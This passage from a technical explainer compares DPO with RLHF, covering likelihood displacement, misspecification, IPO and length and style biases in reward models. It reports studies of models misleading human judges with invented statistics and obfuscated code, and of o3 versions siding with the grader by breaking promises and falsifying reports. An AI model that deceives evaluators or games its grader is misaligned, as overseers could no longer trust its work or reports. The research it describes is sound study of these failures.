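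At β = 1, the policy would reproduce the annotators' 60:40 split. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it would favour the more popular response by about 640 million to one. RLHF with a perfectly accurate reward model has the same optimum, so the amplification comes from the methods' shared objective, which rewards a high average score. Only the KL penalty keeps the less popular response in use. The result is the same whether the 40% had a considered reason for their choice or clicked carelessly.

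### What a training step does

For one comparison, a training step raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with a strength of β times the weight

w = σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)),

where r̂ is the implicit reward. As in the training of a reward model, the weight is the probability currently given to the wrong choice. All implicit rewards are zero at the start, so every comparison begins with a weight of 0.5. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without the weight, it could make the language model degenerate.

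In the 60:40 example, the weights determine where training stops. The popular response wins more comparisons, but as its implicit reward rises relative to the other response's, those comparisons get less weight and the minority's get more. The effects of the two sets of comparisons cancel out when the policy's implicit rewards predict a 60% chance of preferring the popular response.

The weight falls slowly as the policy's probabilities change. For it to drop from 0.5 to 0.12, the implicit rewards must differ by 2. At β = 0.1, this requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of e^20, or almost 500 million. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, a change that large requires an average change of only about 10% per token across 200 tokens.

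### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, log(π/π_ref) for the winner and for the loser. With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +2 and −1, the gap is 3, the implicit rewards differ by 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start. Log-ratios of −5 and −8 give the same gap and the same loss. In the first case, the preferred response has become about seven times as likely as it was. In the second, it has become about 150 times less likely, and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses must have gained what these two lost, but the comparison contains no information about which ones.

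Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred response's probability. It is benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between many training examples. Razin and colleagues removed the last two factors by training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. The model had to answer whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt.

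When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability moved from "Sure" to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" took its place.

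Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can also raise the score of "Yes", as a small invented example shows. A language model represents each token by a vector and scores the token by how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. In this example, the vectors have two coordinates, negativity and emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the internal state in the direction of their difference, (−1, −1). Multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding gives each token's change in score: −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" also gains. "No" and "Never" are similar in meaning, but "No" is less negative, so the difference between them points away from negativity, towards "Yes".

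In RLHF, the policy would have started to answer "Yes" as the probability of that answer rose, and the reward model would have scored those answers. DPO never samples from the policy, so training does not respond to the increase.

The effect also appeared in realistic training, when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred responses. The model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The researchers looked for the comparisons responsible by adding up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response and measuring how strongly the two sums overlapped, relative to the size of the preferred one. Removing the comparisons with the most overlap prevented the damage. This worked better than the common approach of adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate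 the preferred responses. The loss permits displacement, and comparisons between similar responses trigger it.

### DPO against PPO

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, the models continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the training comparisons and scored the final outputs, so the true reward was known. At every KL distance from the reference policy, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

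Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks tokens). Human judges who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time.

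When GPT-4 compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, the result depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which one better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when also asked which was more concise. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it came closer to human judgments. They had noticed that with the simpler prompt GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

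The dialogue test used single exchanges from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4 compared the models' replies with the ones annotators had preferred. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies, and it did about as well as generating 128 replies and picking the one a reward model scored highest. The one PPO-trained model that Rafailov and colleagues could find did no better than its base model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO. Their evidence that DPO beats PPO therefore comes from the other two tasks.

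Later opinion is less favourable to DPO. Lambert, who worked on several open models trained with it, recalls that people did not find data and settings that made it work until the autumn of 2023. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it the standard method for open research. Several open models of 2025, including SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and Olmo 3, still used it or a variant. Lambert judges, from experience rather than a controlled comparison, that DPO produces good models but not the best ones, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better ones.

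Theory gives a reason to expect DPO's best results to fall short of PPO's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), reports that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its data cover the responses of every policy that training might produce. PPO needs coverage only of the best policy's responses, because it generates new responses during training and gets a score for each. The survey uses this result to explain experiments in which PPO beat DPO when the comparisons lacked variety. It also describes two compromises. Developers can repeat DPO in rounds, with fresh responses and labels each time, or keep the old comparisons and measure the KL divergence on new samples.

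### Where DPO and RLHF part ways

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes the policy can give any probability to any response. A real network can't do this because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one response's probability changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) illustrates the consequences this can have, using three responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter.

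Call the responses A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy starts at a third each. Its parameter makes B more likely and A less likely, or the reverse, while C stays nearly constant. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between B and C. B wins 73% of them, as a gap of 1 implies. To match that figure, DPO has to raise B relative to C, and this policy can do so only by lowering A. With β = 10 the results are as follows:

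| Training | A (reward 3) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparisons mostly of B with C | 30.1% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| RLHF with accurate rewards | 35.1% | 31.6% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

DPO has made the best response the least likely, even though the annotators made no systematic error, the data were unlimited and the optimisation was perfect. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have moved the policy in the right direction. RLHF does better here because it fits the scores first and then chooses the available policy with the highest average score. This advantage depends on an accurate score for A, which a reward model would have to learn from the few comparisons that include A. The analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to its starting point.

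Gopalan and colleagues address this with AuxDPO, which gives every response in the data an extra adjustable term. These terms can absorb the parts of the annotators' choices that the policy can't represent, so that fitting them doesn't distort the policy. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the exam questions in MMLU-Pro correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

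In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that, for DPO and RLHF to pursue the same objective, the reference policy also must not too strongly favour the responses that annotators rejected. In the 60:40 example, the two responses started out equally likely. If the preferred one had started at 1% and the other at 99%, multiplying the odds by 58 would have raised it only to 37%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that DPO's loss falls in such a case while the policy still favours the rejected response. The weight w also shrinks as the loss falls, so the policy can get stuck there.

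That conclusion seems too strong. Their own formula implies that RLHF's optimum in the example is also 37%, so DPO agrees with RLHF and both depart from the annotators. It is also unclear that every preferred text should end up more probable than the text it beat, because long texts have tiny probabilities. If tokens have a typical probability of one half, a response that is 100 tokens longer than its rival starts out 2^100 times less likely. At β = 0.1, it would become the more likely of the two only if at least 99.9% of annotators preferred it. A policy can still write good long answers most of the time, because there are so many of them.

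To fix the problem, Yang and colleagues add a margin that makes DPO update the model more strongly on comparisons where the reference policy assigns a higher probability to the response the annotators rejected. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges chat responses, their version had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 13.5% for the model without preference training.

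Both DPO and RLHF also assume that a single score per response can reproduce the annotators' choices. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out what happens to DPO when this is false. Cyclic choices break the rule that score gaps sum to zero around any three responses, but choices with a consistent order can break it too. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. The log-odds from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. If each pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores preserve the order but predict rates of about 66%, 66% and 80% instead of 73% for every pair.

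Wills and colleagues use the average squared size of these sums to measure how far a set of preferences is from having any such scores. They split the best achievable excess loss into a part that a larger network can reduce to nothing and a part that depends on this measure. If the true and predicted probabilities all stay away from 0 and 1, no network can reduce the second part below a certain minimum. Switching to RLHF would not help, because its reward model also predicts choices from score differences.

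A loss close to its minimum doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider two responses so alike that no network of a given kind can give them clearly different scores. A network that scores them equally has nearly the lowest possible loss but hasn't ranked them correctly. This is a worst case, and confusing near-synonyms usually does little harm. They propose requiring a wider score gap between responses that differ more in meaning. This method won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of the generated text.

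### Near-unanimous comparisons

When every annotator prefers the same response, or only one annotator saw the pair, the Bradley–Terry gap between the two responses is infinite. For any positive β, DPO's loss then keeps falling as the policy pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero. In RLHF, the reward model's scores usually stay finite in practice, so the KL penalty can balance them.

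Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) for this problem. Their argument, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports it, is that with near-unanimous data DPO overfits the comparisons at the expense of the KL penalty. They start from a more general objective: take the probability that a response beats another, apply some increasing function to it, and maximise the average minus the KL penalty. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that using the log-odds as that function leads to the same optimum as DPO if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 100%. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, and so doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. Its loss for one comparison is

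(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. At β = 0.1 the target for h is 5, and going past it raises the loss again. When annotators disagree, their comparisons pull h in opposite directions and it settles at (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share who chose the response. For two responses that start out equally likely, the more popular one ends up with these shares of their joint probability:

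| Annotators who prefer it | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| 75% | 99.998% | 92.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The same β means somewhat different things in the two methods, so the columns don't show which method is better. The bottom row matters most because there IPO leaves the rejected response some probability even though the vote was unanimous. In a small synthetic test, DPO overfitted where IPO did not. But like DPO, IPO controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not the probability of either, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

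IPO's results on real models are mixed. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it won 20.4% of contests on AlpacaEval 2, fewer than DPO. In a test by Gopalan and colleagues, it answered 31.7% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, more than DPO. Part of the problem also lies in how developers collect the data. Asking several people about each pair would distinguish real unanimity from the apparent unanimity that a single label always produces.

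### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in their dialogue results late in training and asked whether it was over-optimisation. DPO does suffer from over-optimisation (see the previous section), because its implicit reward, like the score from a separate reward model, is fitted to a limited set of comparisons. The implicit reward can be wrong about responses unlike any in that set, and these responses gain probability when both responses in a training pair become less likely.

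One earlier study that Yang and colleagues review found that DPO's implicit rewards tend to grow without limit, often until even the preferred responses have almost no probability. Another found that the implicit reward predicts preferences considerably worse than a separate reward model does when the test data differ from the training data.

DPO also does less than PPO to keep the policy close to the reference model. In PPO, the KL penalty applies to each response the policy generates, and developers can adjust it during the run. In DPO, the comparisons and β together determine how far the policy will eventually move. Raheja and Pochhi add that the constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training. Developers can raise β or stop training early, but they can't tell when to stop from the loss on the training comparisons, because it can keep falling while the responses get worse.

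### Faults in the comparisons

A better loss can fix some of these problems. The narrow policy class and the runaway fit to unanimous labels come from the algorithm, though the choice of comparisons also affects how severe they are. Other problems come from the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists noisy labels, pairs that differ too little and annotators with different preferences as data quality issues, with separate methods for each.

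Conservative DPO, one of the variants Lambert describes, assumes that a fixed share of labels is reversed. If the share is 10%, the loss is lowest when the policy predicts each recorded choice with 90% probability, so the best gap between the two responses' implicit rewards is ln 9, about 2.2, and the gap doesn't keep growing without limit. Another variant, offset DPO, requires a wider gap where the preference was stronger. To use it, developers need a measure of how strong each preference was, and recording only which response won doesn't provide one.

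Lambert thinks the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the base model and the data. The AlpacaEval results only partly fit that view. DPO scored 11.6 points higher than the model without preference training, and the best variant added another 1.5, but several other variants did much worse than DPO.

Conservative DPO, like the error rate Christiano and colleagues built into their reward network, does not protect against a steady bias. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The comparisons then look the same as if 60% of people had found the longer answer better. If the two answers start equally likely, DPO at β = 0.1 will learn to give the longer one 98% of the time.

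## Length, confidence and errors that raters cannot see

The 60% preference for longer answers was invented, but real comparisons show similar rates. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) guessed that the longer response had won each comparison in three public datasets. The guess was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, where people had compared long answers to general questions, and 59.6% on Stack, where votes on a technical forum decided the winner. It was right 63.1% of the time on RLCD, where a language model had been instructed to write better and worse replies.

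Singhal and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset with PPO. The average response length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To measure how much of the reward gain came from added length, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses were already near the length limit.

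The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the responses before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the lengths closer together, length still accounted for all but 15% of the gain.

Next they dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone. The new reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response hits a target of L tokens (156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD). Language models standing in for human judges compared the results with the model's responses before PPO:

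| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length reward | Win rate of the longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Even if the judges favoured long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples from the starting model was longer than the length-trained model's typical response, but still did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, so the model had to add description. If so, length training may have made the answers somewhat better. It is worrying that a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons did hardly better than length alone.

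The reward models also exaggerated the data's tendency to favor longer responses. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual comparisons through training and found that the reward models' predictions stayed low in confidence for most of them. The confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer response. Length is easy to learn from comparisons, and a reward model can learn it long before it learns what makes an explanation clear.

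Even without exaggeration, a small preference for longer responses would be enough to make the policy strongly favor them. A 55.7% win rate corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.23. With β = 0.04, the weight used in these experiments, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer response by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300.

### Lists, jargon and hedges

Longer answers often contain more lists and technical terms, so a correlation can't show which of these features raised the score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. To vary jargon, for example, a language model rewrote a response to add it, then rewrote that version to remove it, so the same model had rewritten both versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote determined which response was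 preferred.

Four reward models and three commercial language models judged the same pairs. The models favoured a list over prose in 89.5% of cases and a wordier version over a plainer one in 60.1%. People also liked lists, and the reward models mostly agreed with them. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all the features, including agreement with the user, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

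All four reward models learned from the same collection of comparisons. In a sample of that collection, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the inflated version lost. This reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained.

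Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the bias toward length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a correct solution, an incorrect solution and a wordier version of the correct solution to each of a set of school arithmetic problems. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words, respectively. A reward model unaffected by length would score each correct version above the incorrect solution equally often. An older reward model did no better than chance with the ordinary correct solution and much better with the wordy one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one.

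Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. This cut how often reward models picked the correct answer by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models gave the higher score to the blunt answer more often than to the hedged one. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

### Subtracting length

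The simplest correction adds length to the Bradley–Terry formula as a separate influence:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + λ(length of A − length of B)).

Fitting r and λ together and then setting λ to zero gives an estimate of how often A would have won if the two responses had been equally long. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates are based on this idea. Style control on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena extends it to headings, lists, bold type and similar features. These corrections adjust published rankings but don't change the models themselves.

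To change the model, a developer can charge for length during training. If RLHF maximises r − λ × length minus the KL penalty, the earlier derivation of DPO goes through as before, and the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(h_w − h_l + λ(length of y_w − length of y_l)),

where h_w and h_l are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. When the winner is longer, the length term already accounts for part of its win, so the policy has less left to explain. Take the two equally good answers of which annotators choose the longer 60% of the time, and suppose it is 200 tokens longer. With λ = 0.002 per token, the length term is 0.4, almost exactly the gap that a 60:40 split implies. The policy then stays near even odds, where plain DPO would have given the longer answer 98% of the time.

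The calculation works because the answers in the example are defined as equally good. Suppose instead that every extra 100 tokens adds 0.3 points on average for useful content, and another 0.2 because length impresses people. The comparisons show only the total of 0.5. A correction that removes the whole effect of length also removes the useful 0.3, and the comparisons can't show that it should have removed only 0.2. Someone has to decide beforehand which part of the preference for length reflects merit. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate, since longer answers may be more informative.

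Fein and colleagues explicitly require that length make no difference to the score when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. Scores can still be related to length in general. This standard is reasonable for arithmetic, though a teacher might well think that 477 words on a school sum waste a pupil's time and want the shorter correct solution to score higher. The right length also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a summary should usually be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so a single penalty per token can't suit both.

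Fein and colleagues correct the reward model by changing its internal vectors. They average the vectors over wordy correct solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction p. For a response with internal vector h, the reward model then computes its score from h − (p·h)p, which has no component along p. The correction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise solutions without reducing accuracy on the concise ones, and a similar one reduced the penalty on hedging. The method did little about flattery, which doesn't seem to lie along a single direction.

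A correction can also push the policy towards a different fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the reward models from the arithmetic test, with a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of free-form factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge loses 0.8 points on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for it.

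Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't, in general, show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even when the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set. The corrected reward may look perfect on that set, while the policy trained on it writes kinds of responses that the set doesn't contain. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had gone rather than moved. They advise optimising against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting responses. This would catch a shift among these three features, but not a shift to some other feature.

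### Wrong answers that convince

Annotators can see that an answer is long, but they may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether RLHF makes answers more correct or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

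For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used PPO to train two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One was trained with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other with a general reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study, by writing two or three simple tests. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

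They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, who judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both earned more for correct judgments. True accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but the human judgments did:

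| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They put at least as much effort into judging the model's later outputs, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

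Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contained contradictions or irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent and supported by invented statistics or selective quotation. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, fewer than half as many as the version from before training, which had an error that judges could easily find.

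The reading results now look much less general than they did in 2024. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage and the policy received a version cut to about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the question. In their rerun, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time and optimized the argument instead.

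Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real judges have no time to check long sources. The reply has some merit, since a passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,800 words, which takes most people a quarter of an hour to read, and the judges had three minutes. Still, the 2024 paper had presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text. The human results are a fair measurement of how convincing those models were, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that can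 see the source, would produce models like them.

The programming result has had less scrutiny. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the training or the human study, however, and they don't dispute that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

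### How a false belief becomes a preference

An annotator chooses between two responses based on how she understands them. Suppose she cares only about truth, and values a true answer at 2 points and a false one at 0. Answer A is true but hedged, and she gives it a 50% chance of being true. Answer B is false but fluent, and she gives it a 90% chance. The expected value is 1.0 for A and 1.8 for B, so under the Bradley–Terry formula she picks B with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. A reward model fitted to many such choices scores B 0.8 points higher than A. At β = 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of B over A by almost 3,000. The ordering records her factual mistake as if it were one of her values.

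More annotators would not help, because a fluent falsehood misleads most readers in the same direction.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) adds annotators' beliefs about what the system in training can do to the formula. In its main example, one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer inland road. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one, so the right choice depends on how well the car will drive after training. In the paper's model, an annotator scores each action by how good it would be if the car went on to drive as she expects, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies to those scores.

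They prove that if an annotator misjudges the worth of an action by at most δ, the trained system's total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.9, this limit is ten times δ. The proof assumes that annotators choose without noise and that the system can learn each situation separately, which isn't true of a neural network. In simulations on a small grid with cliffs, accurate beliefs usually gave the best results.

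Dandekar and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Before comparing clips of legal driving, some participants watched the car drive well, others watched it crash, and a third group saw no video. Among the 138 people in the analysis, those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the third. But the clips they compared came from the same set, and nothing suggests that the groups valued safety differently, so the likely cause is the change in their beliefs about the car.

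The theory doesn't cover beliefs about whether an answer is true, but its structure still applies, because in both cases the annotator judges an option by the consequences she expects.

### How far the remedies reach

Causal methods try to establish which features of a response produced a choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the pair of responses as a treatment and the choice as its outcome, as in a medical trial. Comparisons then support causal conclusions under certain conditions, and ordinary data collection violates two of them:

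- No hidden factor may affect both what annotators see and what they choose. If users write their own prompts, medical experts will ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and also like jargon more than most people do. A reward model could conclude that jargon suits everyone.
- Every combination of the relevant features must occur. Complete answers are rarely short, so the data may contain almost no answers that are both, and then nobody can separate the effect of completeness from that of length.

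Developers can meet the first condition by assigning prompts at random, and come closer to meeting the second by writing the missing combinations, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their rewritten pairs. For length and style, this improves on correlations because it shows how much an extra paragraph of padding changes people's choices. Developers still have to decide whether that effect is desirable.

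Causal methods do much less to correct for raters' false beliefs. An invented statistic does cause people to choose an answer, so even a flawless causal analysis would show that effect. To discount it, one has to know that the statistic is false, which requires checking it.

Better-informed raters can do the checking. The clearest evidence comes from the reading task, where training taught nothing useful until the policy and the reward model had the passage again, and then raised accuracy by 23 points. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits and showing them representative examples of its current behaviour, since flattering examples would only replace one false belief with another. Few developers could afford to check every comparison as carefully as the reading task did, with three to five people answering each question without a time limit. Using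 a language model as the rater is cheaper, but the commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with people most often about length and vagueness.

Verifiable rewards go further where they apply, because the score no longer depends on what the annotator believes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But the programming reward in their main experiment was also an automatic check. It ran two easy tests, while the full set had 34 on average, and training against it produced programs that passed easy tests and failed hard ones. An automatic check keeps false beliefs out of the reward only to the extent that it covers what matters, and no set of tests covers whether an explanation is clear or a poem is good.

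### Siding with the grader

Even a good check may teach a model something its developers didn't intend, because the model can score well either by doing the task as intended or by working out what the grader (the process that assigns the score) rewards. The two strategies produce the same responses as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell whether a model is following what its grader rewards or what its developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. To test honesty, they made two copies each of the earliest and latest versions and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For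 one copy of each version, the documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. For the other copy, they described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished at any cost.

The grader's wishes had to conflict with the leadership's. In earlier trials, the documents had described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please the users.

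In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The rates at which it broke the promise were as follows:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, the scale of Bradley–Terry gaps. The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the main change is the drop to 9% when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

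The researchers also ran the experiment with all four versions on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises. The versions came from a single training run, and training on false documents may have its own side effects. However, the researchers tested several other explanations, and none accounted for the trend.

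The grader in the invented documents gave verifiable rewards, so the finding is directly relevant to the hope that such rewards will keep unwanted signals out of training. They can keep out an annotator's mistake about whether a program works. But a model that keeps its promises because it expects the grader to reward honesty earns the same score as one that would keep them anyway, so further training with that grader does not favour the second model over the first.

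## The helpful and harmless dataset: two instructions in one ordering

Annotators who share the same values and never misread a response can still contradict each other if developers ask them different questions. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected comparisons using two different questions. Crowdworkers hired by Anthropic chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, that offered two responses at each turn. On the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or for help with tasks such as editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest response. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers then recorded as the less preferred one. On both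 tasks, the conversation continued from the response the worker chose.

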